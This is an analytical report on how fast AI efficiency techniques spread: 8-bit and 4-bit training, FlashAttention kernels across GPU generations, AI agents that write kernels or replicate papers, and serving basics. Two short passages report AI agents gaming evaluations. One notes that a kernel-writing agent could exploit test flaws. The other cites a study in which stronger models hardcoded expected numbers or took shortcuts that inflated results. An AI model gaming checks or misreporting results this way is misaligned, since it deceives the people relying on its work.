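The research group Epoch AI tracked how numeric formats spread across the field in *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025). FP16 and bfloat16 were each used in half of new models by about the third year and became the default within five. Epoch AI could identify the format for only 272 of 837 notable models, and the most secretive developers are the most likely to be missing. It also found that early adopters tended to be developers with unusually large training runs, so three years probably overstates the adoption lag among frontier rivals.

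### Eight bits, from the H100 to DeepSeek-V3

Several groups developed 8-bit training separately. In 2019, IBM showed a research chip that used one 8-bit format for the forward pass and another for gradients, according to the trade publication The Next Platform. *Training and inference of large language models using 8-bit floating point* (2023) lists proposals from Tesla in 2021 and from two groups in 2022, and finds the 2022 proposals so similar that the choice between them should rarely matter.

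*FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022), one of that year's proposals, came from Nvidia, Arm and Intel together. It recommends E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for gradients, which need more range. Loss scaling uses one factor for everything, but 8-bit formats have too narrow a range for that, so each tensor (a matrix or other block of numbers) gets its own factor. Software chooses each factor so that the tensor's largest entry falls near the top of the format's range. The tests simulated 8-bit training by rounding values to 8 bits and then multiplying them in 16-bit arithmetic. Three quarters of the way through training, a GPT-3-style model with 175 billion parameters had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 6.68 in the 8-bit run and 6.65 in the 16-bit run.

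Nvidia published this in September 2022, just before the H100, its first chip with 8-bit circuits, reached customers. It also supplied a free library, Transformer Engine, that did the scaling. In November 2023 the start-up Inflection AI announced a model trained on 5,000 H100s in 8-bit mixed precision, using about 10²⁵ operations. This was partial withholding, because Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023) showed rivals that the technique worked at that scale but gave no recipe.

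The next large model known to use 8-bit training, DeepSeek-V3, came 13 months after Inflection-2. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) write that no open large model had trained in 8 bits before theirs, although Nvidia's library had supported it for some time. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that the earlier recipes were not stable enough to save money, and cites DeepSeek's need to write its own kernels as confirmation. Inflection-2 is evidence against the strongest version of that argument, though Inflection never published how much time or money 8-bit training saved.

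DeepSeek's main change was to give each small block of values its own scaling factor, instead of using one factor for a whole tensor. If most values in a tensor are near 0.001 and one outlier is 1,000, software using one factor must multiply everything by 0.448 to fit the outlier within E4M3's limit of 448. The ordinary values become about 0.00045 and round to zero. If each run of 128 values has its own factor, only the other 127 values in the outlier's run are lost. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes runs of 128 for activations and squares of 128 by 128 for weights. Scaling by block reduced the range problem, so DeepSeek could use the more precise E4M3 for gradients too.

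DeepSeek's engineers found that their H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products. In a test that summed 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2 per cent. They worked around this by moving the partial sum to an FP32 register after every 128 products. They also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, such as attention and the expert router, in 16 or 32 bits.

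On two smaller models trained for about a trillion tokens, the loss from DeepSeek's 8-bit training stayed within 0.25 per cent of a bfloat16 run, a difference DeepSeek attributes to ordinary randomness. In theory 8-bit multiplication doubles the speed, but Nvidia estimated the gain from DeepSeek's recipe at only 38 per cent, according to the web notes *low precision training*. That agrees with Nvidia's *Faster Training Throughput in FP8 Precision with NVIDIA NeMo*, which reports H100 speedups over bfloat16 of 1.30 times for a model of 8 billion parameters and 1.53 times for one of 405 billion. A compute multiplier of 1.3 to 1.5 is still worth having. DeepSeek released its 8-bit multiplication kernels and parallelism code two months after the report.

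### Four bits in 2025 and 2026

Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, added circuits for 4-bit multiplication and for block scaling. The 4-bit format E2M1 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives, so it relies on scale factors to cover a wider range of values. In Nvidia's format, NVFP4, every 16 values share an 8-bit factor, and the whole tensor has a further factor in FP32. A rival industry format, MXFP4, shares a factor among 32 values and restricts that factor to powers of two.

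The format alone was not enough, since training failed when every linear layer used it. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), which Nvidia published in September 2025 with code in Transformer Engine, adds four measures:

- About 15 per cent of the linear layers, mostly at the end of the network, stay in higher precision.
- Before computing the weight gradients, the software replaces each group of 16 inputs with sums and differences of them (a Hadamard transform), which spreads an outlier over the group. It does this to both matrices, so the effect cancels in the product.
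- Weights share factors in squares of 16 by 16, so that the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights.
- Gradients round up or down at random. A value of 2.4 becomes 2 six times in ten and 3 four times in ten, which is right on average.

Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens using 4-bit precision. Its loss was within 1 per cent of an 8-bit run's for most of training and slightly over 1.5 per cent higher at the end. The 4-bit model scored 62.58 per cent on a hard general-knowledge test, compared with 62.62 per cent for the 8-bit model. It was nearly three points behind on coding, a gap Nvidia suspects is noise.

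*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a later, larger run, in which Nvidia trained a model of 120 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens. Some weight gradients still rounded to zero, reaching 7 per cent by the end of training. In a comparison on a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zeros as bfloat16. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model of 550 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. To compare the formats without training a second copy in bfloat16, Nvidia switched to bfloat16 at three points in the run, trained for another 74 billion tokens each time, and found an average difference in loss below 0.4 per cent.

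Researchers outside Nvidia are more cautious. *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (Anand and Su, 2025), a study done at Harvard, found consistent instabilities in block-scaled training and ways to reduce them. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares recipes on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters and also finds, as Nvidia does, that some layers must stay in higher precision.

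Training in 4 bits brings much smaller speed gains than the chips' peak rates suggest. GB200, a Blackwell product, can multiply 4-bit numbers four times as fast as bfloat16 numbers. Nvidia's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on GB200 1.59 times as fast in 4 bits as in bfloat16, and 1.33 times as fast in 8 bits. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), which describes a small model trained with Nvidia's recipe, reports a speedup of about 1.2 times. Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* advertises training 1.9 times as fast as in 8 bits for a 405-billion-parameter model. A faster chip may account for part of that gain, because Nvidia specifies equal hardware only for a separate comparison of serving speeds.

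### Why one customer's silence matters little

| Technique | Early known use | Chips on sale | Published recipe | Early large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 with loss scaling | 2017, Baidu and Nvidia | V100, 2017 | October 2017 | GPT-3, 2020 |
| bfloat16 | about 2017, Google | A100, 2020 | 2018, Google and Intel | Gopher, 2020 |
| 8-bit | 2019, IBM research chip | H100, late 2022 | September 2022 | Inflection-2, November 2023 |
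| 4-bit | by early 2025, in simulation | Blackwell, around the end of 2024 | September 2025 | Nemotron 3 Super, March 2026 |

For both 8-bit and 4-bit training, the first large model known to use the new chips appeared a little over a year after the chips arrived. Without chips that support it, low-precision training offers little gain. In *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to use 4-bit numbers on chips of the H100's generation, which have no circuits for them. They could store and send data in 4 bits, but had to do the main multiplications in 8. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar method, in which the software rounds the experts' weights to 4 bits during the last stage of training, then converts them to 8 for the calculation.

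Chip makers have a commercial reason to close the remaining gap. A customer who cannot train in 4 bits has no reason to pay for 4-bit circuits, and Nvidia's post presenting its 4-bit recipe also recommends GB200 and GB300 as ideal for using it. Nvidia had already given away Megatron-LM, and in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) it promised to release the models' weights, training software and recipes. It also works directly with customers. Inflection AI's *Announcing our collaboration with NVIDIA and CoreWeave on MLPerf* (2023) reports that the three companies jointly entered a training benchmark that year, using 3,500 of Inflection's H100s. Smaller buyers benefit as well. The translation company DeepL trained its language models in 8 bits on a cluster of 544 H100s.

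Competing chip makers have the same motive. In *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*, Cim, Arora and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at AMD, trained an 8-billion-parameter model in 4 bits on an AMD chip, eight months after Nvidia published its recipe. Each step was 20 per cent faster than in 8 bits, but the model needed 8 to 9 per cent more tokens to reach the same quality, which left a net gain of 9 to 10 per cent. Random rounding and randomised Hadamard transforms, both part of Nvidia's recipe, made training fail, but it worked with a fixed transform. The formats and models differed, so the failure doesn't show that Nvidia's recipe is wrong, but recipes evidently need rework when they move between chips.

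If DeepSeek had kept its block scaling secret, a rival that was buying new chips would have lost little. The idea was already public in the industry's block-scaled formats, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips perform the scaling in hardware. Nvidia measured 8-bit training with block scaling on Blackwell using the April 2025 version of its software, four months after DeepSeek's report. A rival that still relied on H100s would have had to find its own workaround or accept Nvidia's cruder scaling, so the secrecy could have mattered to it until it replaced its chips.

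Developers can adopt a low-precision technique only once a chip that supports it is released, and some adopt it much later. Meta trained Llama 3.1 in bfloat16 on H100s in 2024, although the chips had 8-bit circuits and Nvidia's recipe was free. Private know-how gives a developer some advantage between the chip's release and its rivals' adoption of the technique. The 13 months between Inflection-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are the best available measure of how long a working 8-bit recipe for large models could stay unpublished. Inflection's lead may have been shorter, because other closed developers may have had such a recipe too. The advantage was equivalent to having perhaps 1.3 to 1.5 times the computing power.

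### Chips that a firm keeps for itself

A firm that designs chips only for its own use has no outside customers who need to learn how they work. The clearest example is Google's first TPU, which ran trained models but could not train them. Norrie and colleagues date its use to about 2015. *Cloud TPU* (Chao and Saeta, 2019) recounts that Google deployed it internally and presented it at a conference in 2016, so Google withheld it for about a year. Even after the announcement, rivals could not buy the chip, and software written for it would have been useless on theirs. They were held back by the time it takes to design and manufacture a chip, which disclosure does little to shorten.

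Designing a chip in-house does much less to keep its number format exclusive. Tesla designed formats for its own chip, but IBM had already trained in 8 bits, and chip makers followed with their own proposals in 2022, within about a year. Even if Tesla had kept its formats secret, rivals would still have had 8-bit training when the H100 arrived. Google, like the chip makers, soon had a commercial reason to promote its bfloat16 format, because it rented out TPUs. Wang and Kanwar's guide to bfloat16 ends with an invitation to contact a Google Cloud salesperson.

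A firm can keep a technique private for longer when nobody else sells the chip it runs on, but rivals only need an equivalent that works on chips they can buy. Google's secrecy about bfloat16 would have delayed rivals by a full chip generation only if bfloat16 had been much better than anything Nvidia offered, but FP16 with loss scaling on Nvidia chips was nearly as good.

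## Attention kernels, by human experts and by AI agents

A new chip has its number formats built in, but someone still has to rewrite the most important kernels before software can make full use of it. Attention is among the hardest kernels to write well. The history of the best-known attention kernel, FlashAttention, shows how long skilled engineers took to produce each of its four versions. It can't directly show how long a technique stays secret, because every version was open source. In 2026, an AI agent did comparable work in a week.

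### Why standard attention is slow

Attention is the part of a transformer in which each token gathers information from other tokens. For every token, each attention head computes three short lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. A function called softmax then takes the exponential of every score in a row and divides by their sum, which turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The output for each token is the average of the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and leaving out a constant scaling factor:

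S = QKᵀ

P = softmax(S), row by row

O = PV

For N tokens and queries of d numbers each (usually 64 or 128), Q, K, V and O each have N rows and d columns, but S and P each have N rows and N columns. With 8,192 tokens and d equal to 128, one 16-bit score matrix takes about 134 MB per head, while Q, K, V and O together take about 8 MB.

A GPU has a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. An A100 reads its 40 to 80 GB of main memory at 1.5 to 2 trillion bytes a second. Each of its 108 processors also has 192 KB of fast on-chip memory, with a combined speed of about 19 trillion bytes a second. The standard implementation of attention computes S and writes it to main memory, reads it back to apply softmax, writes P, and reads P back to multiply it by V. In the 8,192-token example, these four transfers move 134 MB each, or 537 MB in all, which takes 0.27 milliseconds at 2 trillion bytes a second.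 The two matrix multiplications need about 34 billion operations, which an A100 could finish in 0.11 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units spend most of the time waiting for data.

### FlashAttention step by step

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) removed most of those trips by never writing S or P to main memory. The softmax makes this hard because its weights depend on the sum over a whole row, and a row doesn't fit in fast memory along with everything else. The exponentials can also overflow, since even the exponential of 89 is too large for a 32-bit number. Software avoids this by subtracting the largest score in the row from all the others, which doesn't change the weights, but it may not find that score until the end of the row.

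FlashAttention deals with both problems by keeping a running maximum and a running sum for each row. In the slightly simplified order that the second version uses, the steps are:

1. The GPU loads a block of queries into fast memory, followed by the first block of keys and values. This division into blocks is called tiling.
2. It computes the scores for these blocks only, and records the largest score m in each row.
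3. It takes the exponential of each score minus m, adds the exponentials up to get ℓ, and uses them to form a weighted sum of the values.
4. It loads the next block of keys and values. If a larger score turns up, it multiplies the old ℓ and the old weighted sum by e^(old m − new m) before adding the new terms.
5. After the last block it divides the weighted sum by ℓ and writes the result to main memory.

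Suppose a query has scores 1, 3 and 4, and the matching values are the single numbers 10, 20 and 30. The first two scores are in one block and the third is in another.

| Stage | m | ℓ | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first block | 3 | e⁻² + 1 = 1.135 | 10e⁻² + 20 = 21.35 |
| Rescaled by e^(3−4) = 0.368 | 4 | 0.418 | 7.86 |
| After the second block | 4 | 0.418 + 1 = 1.418 | 7.86 + 30 = 37.86 |

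Dividing 37.86 by 1.418 gives 26.70. An ordinary softmax over all three scores gives weights of about 0.035, 0.259 and 0.705, and the same average of 26.70, because the method is exact apart from rounding.

Training also needs a backward pass, which uses P to compute the gradients. A standard implementation keeps P in memory. FlashAttention keeps only the output and the row statistics, and recomputes each block of P as needed. This adds arithmetic but saves so much memory traffic that the backward pass gets faster. Dao and colleagues measured both passes on an A100, with a GPT-2 model reading 1,024 tokens at a time. FlashAttention increased the number of operations from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, but cut main-memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and the time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

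The FlashAttention paper also derives how memory traffic grows with sequence length N and head dimension d. Standard attention moves on the order of Nd + N² numbers, while FlashAttention moves on the order of N²d²/M, where M is the number of values that fit in fast memory. With d at 64, d² is 4,096, and 100 KB of fast memory holds about 50,000 16-bit numbers. Ignoring constants, the formulas predict a twelvefold saving, close to the measured ninefold saving. The paper also proves that no exact method can improve on this growth rate across all sizes of fast memory. Later versions of FlashAttention gained most of their speed by keeping the arithmetic units busier, which depends much more on the particular chip.

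### How much the 2022 version was worth

Dao and colleagues timed whole training runs on eight A100s:

| Model and text length | Compared with | Time before | Time with FlashAttention | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, 512 tokens | Nvidia's record in the MLPerf 1.1 speed contest | 20.0 minutes | 17.4 minutes | 1.15 |
| GPT-2 small, 1,024 tokens | Hugging Face's library | 9.5 days | 2.7 days | 3.5 |
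| GPT-2 small, 1,024 tokens | Megatron-LM | 4.7 days | 2.7 days | 1.7 |
| GPT-2 medium, 1,024 tokens | Hugging Face's library | 21.0 days | 6.9 days | 3.0 |
| GPT-2 medium, 1,024 tokens | Megatron-LM | 11.5 days | 6.9 days | 1.7 |

The often-repeated threefold speedup was measured against a library written for convenience. A rival with good engineers would have been using something like Nvidia's code, and would have gained 15 to 70 per cent on texts this short.

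A faster attention kernel speeds up training more when the context is longer. The first version of FlashAttention made training a model of 1.3 billion parameters 1.3 times as fast with 2,000 tokens of context and 2.4 times as fast with 8,000, according to speeds given in *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023). The gain tends to be smaller in wider models, where attention is a smaller part of the arithmetic. By the usual count of operations, the ratio of attention's arithmetic to everything else in a typical transformer is about N/6h, where N is the number of tokens in the context and h is the width of the model. GPT-3 has a width of 12,288 and read 2,048 tokens at a time, so its ratio was about 3 per cent. At 131,072 tokens, the same model would do more arithmetic in attention than in all its other operations combined. An attention kernel was therefore a modest compute multiplier for the large models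 of 2022, and became much more valuable as developers lengthened the context.

### The idea was already in the air

Most of the ingredients of FlashAttention were public before it appeared in May 2022. At Nvidia, Milakov and Gimelshein (2018) worked out the running maximum and sum in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax*, inspired by a 1962 method for computing variance in one pass. They wanted to speed up softmax on its own, and by reading the scores twice instead of three times they made it up to 30 per cent faster on a V100. They also pointed out that merging softmax with the layer before it would avoid another trip to memory, but added, "This change is more challenging though." In attention, the operation before softmax is the multiplication of queries by keys, so they had described a large part of FlashAttention.

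Next, at Google, Rabe and Staats (2021) calculated attention block by block in *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory*, combining running statistics with recomputation five months before FlashAttention. At 16,384 tokens, they cut the extra memory by a factor of 59 when running a model and 32 when computing gradients. On Google's TPU, their version was 13 per cent slower than standard attention in the forward pass and 35 per cent slower with gradients. They suggest that standard attention already balanced the TPU's arithmetic and memory use, which left less waiting time to remove. Their goal was to save memory, whereas Dao and colleagues wanted to reduce memory traffic and so merged all the steps into a single GPU kernel.

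Nvidia had also published a merged attention kernel, called FMHA, which almost every entrant using Nvidia chips ran in the BERT round of MLPerf 1.1. It handled at most 512 tokens, ran only on the A100, and still wrote the attention matrix to main memory during training. Dao and colleagues built FlashAttention starting from FMHA's code, which the Nvidia engineer who wrote it explained to them. On short texts the two kernels ran at similar speeds, with FlashAttention 4 per cent slower at 128 tokens and 5 per cent faster at 512.

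If Dao and colleagues had kept FlashAttention to themselves, others might have rediscovered it soon. Google's researchers had published the same block-wise calculation five months earlier, and anybody could download Nvidia's kernel and extend it. Hardware would not have been an obstacle either. Barnett estimates that the FlashAttention paper's experiments took 6.2 × 10²⁰ operations, about 0.2 per cent of the number used to train GPT-3, and most of those went into training models to demonstrate the gains.

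A public idea can also go unused for years if nobody is looking for it. Milakov and Gimelshein's hint was public for four years before anyone published a kernel that followed it up. Rabe and Staats learned only after their first draft that Jang and others had published part of their method in 2019, and they write that the community seemed simply to have overlooked the trick. It probably went unused because few people needed it while models processed 512 or 2,048 tokens at a time. By 2022 demand for longer contexts was growing, so a delay of months seems more plausible than another four years. The two papers of 2021 and 2022 aren't fully independent evidence for this, since Dao and colleagues had discussed the algorithm with Rabe and Staats.

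### From one repository to the standard libraries

Outsiders reimplemented the idea quickly once it was public. Rabe and Staats published in December 2021, and they credit two reimplementations that had features theirs lacked. One is dated 2021, so it must have taken less than a month, and the other is dated 2022.

FlashAttention came with working code, so its adoption lag is the only lag to measure. By July 2023, 14 months after the paper, Driss Guessous had built it into PyTorch, one of the most widely used libraries for training models. Daniel Haziza had written a version for the xformers library, and Phil Tillet had written another in Triton, a GPU kernel language that OpenAI hosts. Dao reports wide use in large training runs by the same date. Fourteen months is an upper limit on the lag, because developers could download the original code on the first day.

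Publication also brought improvements back to the inventor. Tillet's version swapped the order of the two loops and spread a single long text over many processors. Dao adopted both ideas in the second version of his own kernel and credited Tillet with them. A firm that keeps a kernel private gives up this kind of help, and this reduces any lead it gains from secrecy.

### A new kernel for each new chip

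The first FlashAttention reached only 25 to 40 per cent of an A100's peak speed, while a good matrix-multiplication kernel reaches 80 to 90 per cent. Dao closed much of the gap in July 2023 with three changes. The first was Tillet's way of dividing a long text among processors. The second reduced the operations that aren't matrix multiplications, which take an A100 about sixteen times as long per operation. The third gave each group of threads its own share of the queries instead of the keys, so the groups no longer had to exchange partial results. FlashAttention-2 ran at 50 to 73 per cent of peak.

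On an H100 the same code reached only about 35 per cent of peak speed, because it used none of the chip's new instructions. Dao predicted in 2023 that using them would make it 1.5 to 2 times as fast, and *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) achieved that range a year later. The H100 performs multiplications about 250 times as fast as exponentials. With a head dimension of 128, attention needs 512 multiplication operations for each exponential, so the exponentials can take half as long as all the multiplications. FlashAttention-3 overlaps the two kinds of work by having two groups of threads take turns, so that one group computes its softmax while the other uses the matrix units. This change alone raised the speed from 570 to between 620 and 640 trillion operations a second. With further overlap the kernel reached 740 trillion, or 75 per cent of peak.

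Then Nvidia changed its instructions again. According to PyTorch, FlashAttention-3 did not run on Blackwell because the matrix instruction it relied on no longer existed. Blackwell also doubled the speed of matrix multiplication without speeding up exponentials to match. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), FlashAttention-4 gets round this bottleneck by approximating some exponentials with polynomials, which other parts of the chip can compute, and by skipping the rescaling of the running maximum where it can. Lambda's *FlashAttention-4 gives the NVIDIA Blackwell platform its most optimized attention kernel yet* reports a top speed of 1,613 trillion operations a second, 71 per cent of the chip's peak.

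| Chip | On sale | Open kernel that uses it well | Share of peak | Time from chip to kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | FlashAttention-2, July 2023 | 50–73% | about 3 years |
| H100 | late 2022 | FlashAttention-3, July 2024 | up to 75% | about 20 months |
| Blackwell | around the end of 2024 | FlashAttention-4, March 2026 | up to 71% | about 15 months |

The wait has become shorter, though three cases are weak evidence of a trend. One reason may be that the basic algorithm already existed. Another may be that Nvidia's engineers helped write the later versions. Shah and colleagues worked at Nvidia, Meta, the consultancy Colfax Research, the start-up Together AI and two universities.

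These waits set a rough limit on the lead that a private kernel could have given. A developer that had secretly written the equivalent of FlashAttention-3 on the day it received its first H100s would have run attention about twice as fast as rivals relying on open code for some 20 months. Its lead in training as a whole would have been much smaller. In Dao's tests, FlashAttention-2 roughly doubled the speed of the attention kernel but sped up training by only 4 to 8 per cent with a context of 2,000 tokens and 29 per cent with 8,000. The lead would also have ended when everybody moved to Blackwell, because the private kernel would not have worked there either.

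### Who had a fast kernel first

For both the H100 and Blackwell, good kernels existed before the open versions. Nvidia distributes a library called cuDNN, which customers can run but whose source code they cannot read. This is an unusual form of partial withholding, because rivals get the benefit of the technique without the explanation. Shah and colleagues note that cuDNN 9 already used the H100's new instructions, as did ThunderKittens, a set of tools for writing kernels. On long texts, FlashAttention-3 was faster than cuDNN in 16-bit arithmetic, but in 8-bit arithmetic it only matched cuDNN or was slower in some settings. PyTorch likewise reports that cuDNN supported attention on Blackwell early and ran it well. Any customer could therefore have had much of the speed before the dates in the table, and a rival's private kernel would have competed with Nvidia's as well as with the open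 one.

The public record doesn't show whether AI developers had private equivalents of FlashAttention before it was published. OpenAI had its own fast kernels when it trained GPT-3, but nothing in the GPT-3 paper shows that they worked like FlashAttention. Dao mentions that by July 2023 GPT-4 could read 32,000 tokens and Anthropic's Claude 100,000. A full score matrix for 100,000 tokens would take up 20 GB per head, so Anthropic must have used some method that avoids storing it. But FlashAttention had been public for a year by then, so this isn't evidence of an earlier private invention.

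Attention kernels have kept improving since FlashAttention-4, but in smaller steps. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, draft of September 2026) comes from Meta and Colfax, and Shah also helped to write FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4. It replaces the running maximum with a fixed number where that is safe, so the GPU doesn't have to keep correcting earlier results. Over 24 test settings, the new kernel was on average 7.3 per cent faster than FlashAttention-4. It was 13 per cent faster in the forward pass when every token could attend to every other, but 1.5 per cent slower in the causal forward pass, where each token attends only to earlier ones, as in most language models. The open kernel already reaches more than 70 per cent of the GPU's peak throughput, so a private one cannot be very much faster at the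 same precision.

Lower precision leaves more room for improvement. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) adapts FlashAttention-4 to 4-bit numbers. It is apparently the work of one person, who discloses that AI tools helped write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper.

### Agents that write kernels

Kernels suit AI agents because a program can grade the result by checking that the new kernel gives the same output as a trusted one and then measuring its speed. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, is a well-known system that uses such scores. It keeps a collection of programs, picks promising ones by fixed rules, uses a language model to write an improved version, and tests it. Outsiders built an open-source version, OpenEvolve, in the same year.

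In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave the agent much more freedom. Working at Nvidia, they had a general coding agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write an attention kernel for the B200, a Blackwell chip. The agent decided what to read, what to change and when to test. It had Nvidia's programming manuals, the chip's specifications, and existing kernels, including the source code of FlashAttention-4. The system kept a new version only if its output was correct and it was at least as fast as the best so far.

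The agent ran for seven days without human help. It explored more than 500 ideas, about one every 20 minutes, and kept 40 versions. The others gave wrong answers, ran more slowly, or looked unpromising after a closer measurement. Long runs can stall or repeat themselves, so a supervising program suggested new directions when progress stopped.

| Task | Time allowed | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
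| Causal attention, forward pass | 7 days | FlashAttention-4 | 5.0–10.5% faster |
| Causal attention, forward pass | same run | cuDNN 9.19.1 | 0.4–3.5% faster |
| Attention without the causal mask | same run | cuDNN 9.19.1 | 1.8–2.4% faster on long texts, no clear gain on short ones |
| Grouped-query attention | 30 more minutes | FlashAttention-4 | up to 9.3% faster |
| GatedDeltaNet, an alternative to attention | 7 days | Flash Linear Attention, an expert-written library | up to 4.1 times as fast |
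| Three other kernels, including one for mixtures of experts | 24 hours each | expert-written reference code | 1.1–1.6 times as fast |

The best kernel reached 1,668 trillion operations a second. Chen and colleagues write that FlashAttention-4 and cuDNN each took months of manual work on Blackwell, and the agent outperformed both in the same month the FlashAttention-4 paper appeared. Comparing the agent's week with those months isn't fair, however, because the agent started with the results of that work. Its 32nd version still divided the chip's registers (its fastest storage) among groups of threads in the same proportions as FlashAttention-4.

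Some of the changes were still new. In the agent's 19th version, the threads checked at every step whether the running maximum had changed, and skipped the rescaling if it had not. This check forced them to wait for one another. The agent removed it, so the threads always compute a factor and use 1 when no rescaling is needed. This wastes a little arithmetic but avoids the waiting, and it made attention without the causal mask 8.1 per cent faster. Later the agent found that one group of threads was running out of registers while another had some to spare. Moving a few to the group that was short gave another 2.1 per cent speedup.

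An agent can cheat on a speed test by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of finding a better program. Scoring wrong outputs as zero prevents the crudest form of this. A kernel could still be fast only in the tested settings, and the agent searched on the same settings that Chen and colleagues used for the final comparison. The quick success with grouped-query attention, where several query heads share one set of keys and values, is some evidence that the gains are real. However, Chen and colleagues tested only the forward pass for attention, and training also needs the backward pass, which is harder to write.

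The agent's freedom also improved its results. On three other attention tasks, Chen and colleagues compared it with OpenEvolve and two similar systems, giving each the same time on an H100. The agent's kernels were about 31 per cent better than those from the best of the other systems.

### Agents that reproduce papers

When a firm publishes a paper without code, rivals have to fill in whatever the paper leaves out. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents can do this. They took 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its use in science, and blacked out one figure at a time to make 310 tasks. The agent has to reproduce the missing figure by running the experiment, on a smaller scale if necessary. It gets 60 minutes, one seventh of an H200 GPU, and internet access. A second AI system then inspects the code and the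 result and gives a score between 0 and 1, partly for doing the experiment the paper describes and partly for honesty.

They also trained their own agent, Faraday, on 242 of the tasks. It has 27 billion parameters and uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to write the code. On the remaining 68 tasks it scored on average 6 per cent higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8 per cent higher than GPT-5.5 alone. So a small model trained to plan experiments can improve on a far larger one, which suggests that deciding what to do is a harder part of replication than coding.

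Falck and colleagues found that the stronger general models were more likely to write expected numbers into the program instead of producing them with the method, or to take shortcuts that made a result look better than it was. A rival that asked an agent to reproduce a systems paper would run the same risk, but it would find out sooner because it could check the kernel's outputs and measure its speed. Most other research has no such test, which is why Falck and colleagues say they didn't use methods like AlphaEvolve.

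An hour of work on part of a GPU is also far less than reproducing a training system requires. None of these tasks tests how well an agent could work from a report like DeepSeek's, where the missing details concern thousands of chips.

### Disclosed and undisclosed ideas

Replicating a paper is reimplementation, and the results above suggest that agents can greatly shorten the reimplementation lag when the idea fits in one kernel and the paper describes it. Whether they shorten the rediscovery lag depends on how far the hidden idea is from what is already public.

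Chen and colleagues' experiment comes close to directly testing how fast a rival could replicate a small improvement to a public kernel. If a firm had found the 8.1 per cent gain from removing the check and kept it private, a rival with the same agent and the public source code of FlashAttention-4 would have found it within a week of starting to look. The GatedDeltaNet result may be more informative. Far fewer experts have worked on that kernel than on attention, so the public version still had room for a fourfold gain. Private kernels probably give their owners the largest advantage where few experts have worked on the public version, and an agent found this fourfold gain in seven days too.

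Nobody has shown that an agent could have invented FlashAttention. Today's models were trained on the papers, so they cannot truly rediscover it. A fair test would need a model trained only on text from before May 2022, or a firm willing to reveal a major secret after outsiders' agents had searched for it. The closest evidence is the agent's list of improvements, all of which refine the existing design. They show skill at working out what slows a chip down, but none changes the method as much as the move from storing the score matrix to recomputing it.

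The speed also depends on how little hardware the tests need. The agent could try an idea every 20 minutes because a kernel runs on one chip, and Chen and colleagues ran each of the 24-hour tasks on a single B200. Parallelism methods have to be tested on a cluster, and 500 attempts would occupy a cluster that its owner wants for training. Agents should therefore shorten the lag for kernels well before parallelism. A later section covers the effect on the overall estimate.

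## Techniques for serving models to users

Serving a model to users means deciding which requests the chips work on at each moment and what the chips keep in memory. Daniel, Shen and colleagues (2023) observe in *How continuous batching enables 23x throughput in LLM inference* that serving accounts for most of the computing cost of most real applications. Serving techniques may be harder to hide than training methods, because every customer can see what a request costs and how quickly the answer arrives. Outsiders had versions of the main techniques within about a year of disclosure, and in one case within seven weeks. But the inventors had published nearly all of the methods, so this visibility may have had little to do with the speed of replication.

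### One token at a time

A language model answers a request in two phases. The first, called prefill, processes all the tokens of the prompt at once, using attention kernels such as FlashAttention, and produces the first token of the answer. The second, called decoding, produces the remaining tokens one by one, because each depends on the token before it.

Every decoding step reads all the model's parameters from memory. Meta's OPT-13B has 13 billion of them, which take up 26 GB. An A100 GPU reads about 1.5 trillion bytes a second, so a step takes at least 17 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, so with a single user the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

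Attention also needs the keys and values of every earlier token. These don't change as the answer grows, so the server stores them in a key-value cache. Suppose a prompt and its answer are 500 tokens each. Without the cache, the model would process 500 tokens to produce the first new one, 501 to produce the second, and so on, for a total of 374,750, compared with 999 with the cache.

The cache takes up a lot of memory. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of about 800 KB per token for OPT-13B. Each of the model's 40 layers stores a key and a value for the token, and each of these is a list of 5,120 two-byte numbers. A text of 2,048 tokens, the longest the model can handle, needs about 1.6 GB. On an A100 with 40 GB, the parameters leave about 12 GB for the cache, enough for seven such texts.

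### Continuous batching and the Orca patent

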